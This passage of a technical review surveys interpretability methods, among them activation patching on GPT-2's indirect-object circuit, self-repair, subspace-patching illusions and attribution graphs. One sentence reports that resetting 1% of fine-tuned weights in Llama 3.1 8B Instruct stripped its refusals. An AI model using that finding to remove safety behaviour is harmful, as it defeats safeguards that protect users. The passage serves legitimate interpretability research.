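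| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition with the help of previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute more when the name movers are off |

They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes a head's effect only along chosen paths. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they gave it the activation from a sentence with three unrelated names and held all other heads at their clean activations. This revealed the name movers and the negative name movers. They then looked for heads that directly affected the name movers' attention, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued back to the heads that detect repetition.

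"Interpretability in the Wild" uses other tests besides these scores to work out what each group of heads does. If a name mover attended fully to a name, its output would put that name among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers also replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs that pointed to the wrong name's position. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". When they reversed the information about both the position and the name, it fell to −3.16, close to the negative of its normal value. The output of these heads therefore affects which name the model selects, not just whether it can answer.

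The circuit also suggested a way to mislead the model. With an added sentence that repeats "Mary", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

Wang and colleagues' account still has gaps. They didn't patch the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task when all of those after the first are removed. The circuit's 26 heads alone gave 87% of the normal logit difference, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits.

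### The same heads scored both ways

Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised and denoised every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, again using three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table shows some of the results, in units of logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
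| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
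| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 is the most important head in the model when measured by denoising, but noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, about 8% of its normal value. Noising the name mover L9H6 even improves the model's performance slightly.

One reason is probably that a clean run contains other heads that write "Mary" and negative name movers that suppress it. The negative name movers act on names they attend to, and the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so they counteract L9H9's contribution less there.

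Denoising misses most of the heads that detect repetition. A clean activation at L3H0 can indicate that a name has occurred before, but it can't make the name movers copy "Mary" from a prompt that doesn't contain the name. Ranking heads by PIE and keeping the top 26 would exclude eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. Noising puts all nine in the top 26.

Noising underrates the four backup heads that most resemble name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Even so, a circuit made of the top 26 heads under noising would include all of them except L9H0.

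Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared the two rankings on other tasks and models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. With the unrelated names it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The lowest value, 0.10, came from GPT-2 XL on a task that involves choosing a later year. A low value doesn't always mean that the top heads have changed, because rank correlation gives as much weight to reshuffling among unimportant heads as among important ones, but the table shows that they did change in GPT-2 small.

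### Removing several heads at once

Single scores also fail to predict what happens when a researcher removes several components. For two components A and B,

effect of noising both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

where xINT is the cross-interaction. If A and B are the two inputs of an OR gate, noising either one does nothing and noising both costs 1, so xINT is 1. If they are the inputs of an AND gate, noising either one already costs 1 and noising both costs no more, so xINT is −1. The signs are the opposite of those for INT.

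Vaidyanathan and colleagues found two partly redundant early MLP layers in the circuit a model uses to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating one layer lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the other lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

With more components, the formula gains a term for every pair, every group of three and so on. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Because of these terms, patching more components can have a smaller total effect. In the indirect object task, noising the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

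The effect of the other 118 heads must therefore depend on whether the circuit is intact. Noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they normally contribute to the right answer. If the circuit has already been noised, noising them too raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they must have been shifting the output toward the wrong name. Researchers often judge a circuit by removing everything outside it, which here would measure only the loss of 1.44 and not show that the same heads can also reduce the logit difference.

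### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers together. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads began to contribute more.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The study compared each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, with the effect of ablating the layer and letting later layers react. For most layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, even though it also deprives later layers of an input. In the middle of the network, later layers compensated for about 70% of the lost direct effect.

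This happened in two ways. Sometimes another attention layer increased its contribution, as a backup would. Late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less, because there was less to suppress and not because they took over the missing function.

On the indirect object task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the loss of the name movers to the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10. Much of the compensation therefore comes from heads that normally lower the correct answer's logit, not from spare copies of the name movers.

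Wang and colleagues guessed that models learn self-repair because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

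self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation step scales up everything that remains, including other heads' contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. This part looks like an artefact, because the ablation itself causes the change in scale.

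They also found that "backup" heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text while the name movers are working. These heads may have a function that the indirect object task rarely requires.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because it is usually incomplete and the most important heads stand out by a wide margin. That may be true on average, but in the indirect object task, ranking heads only by noising would put L9H6, one of the three main name movers, third from the bottom.

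### Overdetermination

A low noising score therefore doesn't show that a component has no role. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual definition of causation, under which an effect would not have happened without its cause. This definition fails in cases that philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the definition implies that neither rock was a cause.

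In Lewis's version of the story, Suzy's rock arrives just before Billy's, which makes it a case of preemption instead. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption too, and adds that ablation should find the main cause but miss the backup. But a perfect backup would hide the main cause too, because the bottle breaks with or without Suzy's throw. Researchers can find name movers by ablation only to the extent that the backup heads fail to compensate for their loss.

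Mueller also says that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add together, so each component still makes a measurable difference. A component is therefore less likely to show no effect at all, but its effect can still fall below the threshold a researcher sets for including it in a circuit.

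Mueller recommends patching in both directions, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. This would find every component in a single AND or OR gate, but it can miss components when gates are combined. Suppose a network has four components, A, B, C and D, none of which reads from another, and gives the right answer if A and B are both clean or if C and D are both clean. Noising only A doesn't change the answer because C and D are still clean, and denoising only A doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. A's PIE, NIE and INT are therefore all zero, although A has the same role as the other three components. Finding A would require patching at least two components together.

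### The contrasting prompt

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which heads look important. Swapping the two names throughout, instead of using three unrelated names, gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The two rankings then agree much better, with a correlation of 0.919. But noising now ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second with unrelated names.

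This is probably because the induction heads signal where the repeated name first appeared, not which name it is. The second name is the repeated one in both the original and swapped sentences, so the signal hardly changes. With three unrelated names, there is no repetition, so the signal disappears and the heads' scores rise. Wang and colleagues had found evidence for this explanation in an earlier test, where they replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position. This had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

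Both noising experiments use the same clean prompt and background, and differ only in the replacement value. L5H5's rank therefore depends on the range of values L5H5 takes, as specificity does. In denoising, a new corrupted prompt also changes the background.

Interaction is closer to what philosophers mean by stability. PIE and NIE measure the effect of the same change in a component against a corrupted background and a clean one. If INT is zero, the effect has the same size in both, which is evidence that it is stable across those two backgrounds but not that it would be the same in a third. Effects can also vary between prompts of the same type. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs was larger than the size of its average.

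Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using narrow contrasts to find what a component responds to and a wide range of prompts to check a whole circuit. For this task, swapping the names would show where the model represents "Mary" and "John", while swapping only the first two would show where it represents their positions.

### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose measuring the interaction term (INT) and using it as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. They argue that each way of eliminating it hides something. Denoising leaves INT out but misses the heads that detect repetition. Choosing a more similar corrupted prompt makes INT smaller but can make the same heads look unimportant. Measuring INT takes only one more patched run for each component and pair of prompts.

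They take the idea from epidemiology. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that this kind of interaction, which statisticians often treat as a nuisance, can carry useful clinical information. For instance, a doctor would want to know that wide venules are dangerous only in people who smoke.

In the indirect object circuit, INT follows the groups of heads fairly well. It is negative for all the name movers and positive for the repetition-detecting heads, the S-inhibition heads, and the negative name movers. A large INT of either sign means that a single score poorly predicts the component's effect in other conditions.

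A positive INT can have different causes, however. L5H5 and L10H7 both have one, but L5H5 supplies information that later heads need, while L10H7 lowers the right answer's logit. Noising L10H7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 if the S-inhibition head L8H6 is already noised. If the name movers are noised instead, L10H7 starts to help.

A negative INT doesn't reliably identify backups either. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 all resemble name movers and have a negative INT, but noising the three name movers changed their NIE by at most 0.02. L10H2 has an INT of only −0.07, but noising the same three name movers raised its NIE from 0.05 to 0.31. These results show that whether a head counts as a backup depends on how one tests it. They don't quite contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, who measured direct effects on the output and replaced the name movers' activations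 with averages instead of activations from a single prompt.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these numbers because Wang and colleagues had already identified the groups by ablating heads together and examining what each one copied or attended to. In a circuit without such labels, a researcher who found a large INT would know to test the component alongside others, but not which ones to choose.

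## Effects created by the intervention itself

Setting a component to zero may give it a value that it never has in an ordinary run. Activation patching can cause a similar problem, even though the copied value comes from a real run of the model. Researchers often copy only part of a component's activation, and that part may never occur with the rest in an ordinary run. The output can then change through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

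### The subspace patching illusion

Researchers patch part of an activation when they suspect that a piece of information lies along a single direction. Let v be a vector of length 1, h the activation in the run they want to change, and h′ the activation in the other run. Patching along v gives

patched activation = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v.

This intervention copies the component of h′ along v and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the model can then behave as if the information had changed even when v doesn't carry that information.

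In a slightly rearranged version of Makelov and colleagues' example, a component's activation on input x is the pair of numbers (x, 0). Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction causally disconnected, because later layers ignore that number even though it varies with the input. They call the second number's direction dormant, because that number is always 0, even though later layers add twice its value to the output. The input also reaches the output directly, bypassing the component, so the output is x + 2 × 0 = x.

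Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5:

| Patched direction | Activation after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both numbers | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Their sum, (1, 1)/√2 | (3, 2) | 5 |

Patching along the sum makes the network behave exactly as if its input were 5, although the component does nothing in ordinary runs. The two activations differ only in the first number, but the patch spreads that difference over both. The second number becomes 2, a value no input produces, and later layers respond to it.

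MLP layers have many directions in which this can happen. Each one in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on what the layer writes. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the indirect object task, where later heads depend on whether the repeated name came first or second. They used gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, best made the model switch names, then measured how much of the logit difference between the correct and wrong names the patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

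| Location | Whole activation | Direction found | Same direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The MLP layer resembles the two-number example. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer, and the direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part. In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. (The disconnected part there is whatever the name movers cannot read when they decide where to attend.)

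Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that the layer learned anything about the task. They report the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. This could explain an earlier finding that researchers can change a fact the model recalls by editing weights in layers that don't seem to store it.

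### Illusion or ordinary geometry?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary along whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and these need not be orthogonal to the directions that later layers ignore. A genuine representation spread over many neurons will therefore usually have a disconnected part, which later layers ignore, and removing that part can weaken the patch.

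Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on the original form of the example, where the direct route is a third number in the same activation, (x, 0, x). The third number carries the input to the output, so its direction is genuine. But later layers read only twice the second number plus the third, so raising the third by 2 and lowering the second by 1 has no effect. Part of the genuine direction lies along this ignored combination. When they remove that part and patch from input 5 into input 1, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full increase.

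That figure depends on the length of the vector left after part of it is removed. Removal shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues leave it short, whereas a patch along a direction uses a vector of length 1. With the length restored, the output rises to 5 and the genuine direction passes. (Wu and colleagues state that restoring the length would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network it removes the discrepancy.) The illusory direction then passes too. Later layers use only one combination of the three numbers, so removing the disconnected part makes the two directions identical. The test separates them only if the direct route lies outside the component, as in the two-number version.

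The verdict therefore depends on where one draws the component's boundary. Makelov and colleagues similarly accept that rotating the axes of the three-number activation puts the illusory direction in the place of the genuine one. They reply that in a real model such a rotation would mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream, and that there is good evidence that different kinds of component have different functions.

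Wu and colleagues also question Makelov and colleagues' experiments. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction, and Wu and colleagues interpret the low rate as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for instance when the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues found each direction from a single pair of facts, so each direction may only force one particular answer.

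These are good reasons to doubt how much the effect matters in practice, but they don't explain the result with random weights. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often share a task, so 47% is a lot of the logit difference to remove through one of them.

Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the alternative explanation holds, in which the MLP layer contains two directions that both carry the name's position and normally cancel out. Near-exact cancellation would have to occur in many layers, including random ones. Under either explanation, the layer as a whole contributes almost nothing to the choice between the names in ordinary runs. The direction's score shows that someone can use the direction to control the output, but it doesn't show that the model uses it that way.

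### Activations outside their natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that even copying a single number, without searching for a direction, can produce an activation unlike any natural one. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that this can happen with almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on real models, and all three produced activations that diverged from the natural ones.

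Grant and colleagues consider a divergence harmless for many purposes if it lies in the behavioural null-space, meaning that adding it to any relevant activation leaves the output unchanged. For example, if later layers respond only to whether one value in the activation is positive or negative, changing that value from 2 to 9 has no effect, even if 9 never naturally occurs alongside the other values. But whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made, because one that later layers cancel does not affect a claim about the final output but could invalidate a claim about a layer in between.

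They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. In their example, a small network adds up the activations of three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive. A researcher tries to make the network classify class B inputs as class A by adding the difference between the two classes' average activations.

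This works for both class B inputs, but in different ways. The first gets a total of 0.5, all of it from a unit that is zero on every natural input. The second gets 0.25 from a unit that class A inputs also use. The same patch therefore produces an artefact on the first input and uses part of the normal route on the second, and the answer alone doesn't show which happened.

A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context signal and a third class, C. After the patch, a signal of 0.8 makes the network answer C, although a signal that weak never produces C on natural inputs. A researcher who tested the patch only with weaker signals would have thought it was safe.

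As a remedy, they test a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss, which they apply while searching for a direction. It increases with the distance between each patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, the penalty reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% with or without it, and the directions found with it worked better on classes left out of the search.

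Grant and colleagues say that the penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but cannot rule them out. They also say that it penalises harmless divergence. Another weakness is that an average of natural activations may not be natural itself. In the three-unit network, class A's average activation produces a total of zero, so the network doesn't assign it to class A.

### Two variables that are always equal

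Staying close to natural activations also has a drawback. The blog post *small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic* describes a network with two inputs, X1 and X2. The network copies X1 to an intermediate variable X3, then copies X3 to the output. X2 has no effect on the output, but X1 and X2 are always equal because the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that the output comes from X2 through X3. This explanation predicts the right output on both inputs and whenever the researcher sets X3 by hand, since the output copies X3. The wrong explanation is a valid simplified description of the network by the formal standard that the post examines. Only an input such as (1, 0) exposes the mistake, because the explanation predicts 0 and the network gives 1.

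A commenter on the post suggests adding the condition that the explanation holds only when X1 = X2. The author replies that the explanation would then make correct predictions but still name the wrong cause. This problem differs from the overdetermination that Mueller discusses, where two causes are each enough to produce the effect. Here only one of the variables is a cause, but the two are always equal in the data, so the data can't show which one it is.

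The same problem arises in language models when two properties always occur together in the test prompts. If every prompt about France is in French and every prompt about Germany is in German, patching whole activations between them cannot show whether a component responds to the country or the language. A researcher can separate the two by writing a prompt about France in German, which is unnatural only relative to the original set. But the activations along two directions may be equal for every possible text, and separating their effects then requires an activation that no text produces.

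### Which interventions count

Under Woodward's condition, one effective intervention is enough to make something a cause, so a dormant direction is a cause of the output. Waters would call it only a potential difference maker, because it doesn't vary. Weber's restriction to normal changes would exclude the patch that activates the direction, but a similar restriction would also exclude the input (1, 0), which is needed to tell X1 from X2. The right range of interventions depends on the question. Explaining why the output varies in ordinary runs requires natural values, but it may take unnatural ones to find out which variable the output is computed from.

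A researcher also has to choose the range before seeing the results. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate why with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged. Omar sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well, and accepts the experiment only when A does not change. By that rule, Sofia's prediction would come true even if B caused A.

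Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this circular reading, every causal model that fits the ordinary data also passes every experiment. Interpretability researchers would reason in the same circular way if they called a patch an artefact whenever its result contradicted their hypothesis.

We know which numbers a patch changes in a neural network, but it is harder to establish whether changing them amounts to changing "the name's position". *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* compares this with the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's example that whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until one specifies how people's weight would change. The essay concludes that people have to judge whether an intervention matches its label. That seems right about the label, but controls can still test whether the effect depends on putting the network in an unusual state.

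### Controls for artefacts

The simplest control is an equally large change in a random direction. If the random change has the same effect, the size of the change probably explains the result. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), directions meant to promote a behaviour had an average gain of 0.124, while random directions of the same length had almost none. Directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels also had almost no effect, as did directions matched for how much they disrupted unrelated prompts.

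A single random direction is not enough as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of outcomes labelled "social" by 7.8 percentage points. Random directions also don't reflect how natural activations vary, which is much more in some directions than in others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore also averages the differences between randomly paired activations, which preserves the natural pattern of variation without any shared concept. *SteerCheck* (2026) instead keeps the original pairs of examples and flips the sign of each difference at random, though the result can still point partly in the original direction.

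Two changes of equal size can also differ in how much they disrupt the model. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a finding by Gurnee about sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features. Replacing an early activation with its rebuilt version changed GPT-2's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector equally far from the original.

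An effect that passes these tests may still not arise the way it does when the model runs normally. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a steering vector designed to switch a Llama model to another task had an effect of 0.824, compared with −0.316 for a random direction of equal length. The direction in which the activation naturally moves when the task changes scored −0.101 at that length. When the researchers shrank the steering vector to the size of the natural change, it had almost no effect.

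Patching the separate parts is a more direct test for the subspace illusion. If a direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has none, the direction is suspect. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream where possible, because there, unlike in an MLP layer, no direct route at the same position can bypass the patch.

A third kind of control measures how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses a distance that accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It flags any activation beyond a set distance, then labels the divergence pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect. This rule also counts a genuine effect as pernicious if it is large and the activation is unusual.

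Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such distances by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could change the answer if an intervention activated them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify exactly which successful interventions relied on them.

On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these artefacts, with AUCs from 0.21 to 0.46. The artefacts were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were, possibly because a small change was enough to activate a planted pathway. AUCs for the type of distance that *reward-lens* uses varied widely across models and tasks, from 0.28 to 0.82.

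Looking further downstream worked better. After each intervention, Liu and Chen forced the later neurons back into the ranges they occupy in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This gave AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUCs fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

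When two variables are always equal on natural inputs, setting them to (1, 0) can activate a hidden pathway that responds to that combination. Requiring each value to occur naturally on its own therefore doesn't prevent the intervention from creating new effects.

The experiments are also relevant to the dispute between Makelov and Wu. When Liu and Chen searched for directions in models with out-of-range pathways, 81% to 100% of the successes on the "he" or "she" task relied on those pathways, so a search can easily find an artefact if one is available. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%, provided that the search could still use the genuine directions.

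Such routes seem to be much rarer in unaltered models. With standard methods, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their usual ranges. Liu and Chen then excluded the most obvious genuine directions from the search. In Pythia-6.9B, the search still succeeded 2,232 times, never through out-of-range activity. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that genuine signals spread over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement did depend on out-of-range activity, always in neurons that are normally active rather than dormant.

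These low rates include only the artefacts that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same test detected 80% to 94% of the artefacts that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron within range.

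## Gradient estimates and attribution graphs

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, which is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small but not for the hundreds of thousands of neurons in the models that Li and Subramani studied. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, which takes three passes through the model regardless of the number of components. Attribution graphs extend the same calculation to the connections between components.

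### Attribution patching

Let h be a component's activation in the clean run and h′ its activation in the corrupted run. M(h) is the output measure in the clean run, and M(h′) is the same measure after a researcher patches in h′. If the two activations are close together, then

M(h′) ≈ M(h) + (h′ − h) · ∇M(h).

The gradient ∇M(h) lists how fast M changes as each number in h increases. Noising measures the drop from M(h) to M(h′), so

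noising effect ≈ (h − h′) · ∇M(h).

Researchers call this estimate attribution patching. One run on each prompt gives h and h′ for every component, and one backward pass (the step that computes gradients during training) gives all the gradients. Using gradients from the corrupted run instead gives an estimate of the denoising effect.

Attribution patching has the same limitations as exact patching. It gives a score of zero to an enabler that is on in both runs, and it can't distinguish a selector from a relay that copies it.

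It also has its own problem when the output levels off. Suppose M(h) = min(h, 1), with h = 3 in the clean run and h′ = 0 in the corrupted run. Patching lowers M from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1.

| Method | Slope | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | not needed | 1 |
| Gradient in the clean run | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient in the corrupted run | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.2 | 0.6 |
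| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 0.33 | 0.99 |

The function is flat at h = 3, so the first gradient estimate misses the effect entirely. It is steep at h′ = 0, and the second estimate extends that slope far past the point where the function levels off. Attention heads can saturate in the same way. If a head gives one token 99.9% of its weight, a small change in that token's score changes the weight at a rate of only 0.001 per unit, although a large change could move nearly all of that weight to other tokens.

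Gradients can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe a tool that reads concepts from a model's middle layers by averaging matrices of derivatives over many token positions. The gradients at some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group, and learns weights that mostly serve to discard the bad groups.

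### Integrated gradients

The last three rows of the table use integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a path between the two runs. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, write it for a component as

score = (h − h′) · (average of ∇M over m steps),

where step i uses a blend of the two inputs that is i/m clean and the rest corrupted. In the example, a third of the path lies where the slope is 1, so the score approaches 3 × 1/3 = 1 as the steps get smaller.

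In a model with many components, blending the inputs changes all the components at once, which changes what the score means. Suppose two components both go from 0 in the corrupted run to 1 in the clean run. Integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.5 whether they feed a smooth AND gate, M = h₁h₂, or a smooth OR gate, M = h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂. Noising would give each component 1 for the AND gate and 0 for the OR gate, and denoising would give the reverse. Integrated gradients averages the noising and denoising effects here, which removes the interaction term that distinguishes the gates.

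In return, the scores add up to the whole difference between the runs. However, Arora and colleagues cite a theorem by Bilodeau and others showing that a method with this property, if it is also linear, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

### Learning a ranking

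Matryoshka attribution, named after Russian nesting dolls, learns the scores by trial and error:

1. Give every component a score s of zero.
2. Choose a pair of prompts and a random budget k, the number of components to leave unpatched.
3. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 with α = σ(s + c). Here σ is an S-shaped function, and c is the constant that makes the weights add up to k.
4. Run the model on the clean prompt, setting each component to α times the value it computes plus (1 − α) times its corrupted value.
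5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to preserve the clean answer, then return to step 2.

At first all the scores are equal, so a budget of a quarter of the components puts every component a quarter of the way from its corrupted value to its clean one. The budget is random, so the first update samples gradients along the whole path between these values. Arora and colleagues prove that on average this update reproduces integrated gradients, with each point on the path weighted by how often its budget is drawn. Later updates differ because the scores then determine which components the method patches together.

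The method produces a ranking rather than effect sizes, since adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a ranking finds circuits in four language models, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95.

The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, patches the rest, and compares the remaining logit difference with the full model's, where 1 is a perfect match. It then averages the result over circuit sizes. A score of 5.6 means that, on average, the circuits favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does. Arora and colleagues trained the scores to maximise the logit difference, which probably put components that suppress the right answer, such as GPT-2's negative name movers, at the bottom of the ranking. A circuit without them would favour the right answer more strongly than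 the full model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit, and add another that counts only how often the right answer beats the alternative and gives small circuits more weight.

Arora and colleagues also ranked the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values removed the model's refusals while preserving its other capabilities. This counts against the enabler explanation, because resetting enablers should have damaged much more than refusals.

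### A copy of the model made of features

None of these scores shows which other components a component works through. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace those paths with attribution graphs, which they built for an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first step in building an attribution graph is to replace the MLP neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated concepts, with the features of a transcoder. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. It therefore models how the layer transforms its input, which a sparse autoencoder does not.

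Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ.

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty for having many active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

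Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. In the 18-layer case, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a set of fairly hard prompts, which the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues close the gap by building a *local* replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, then make two changes to the copy:

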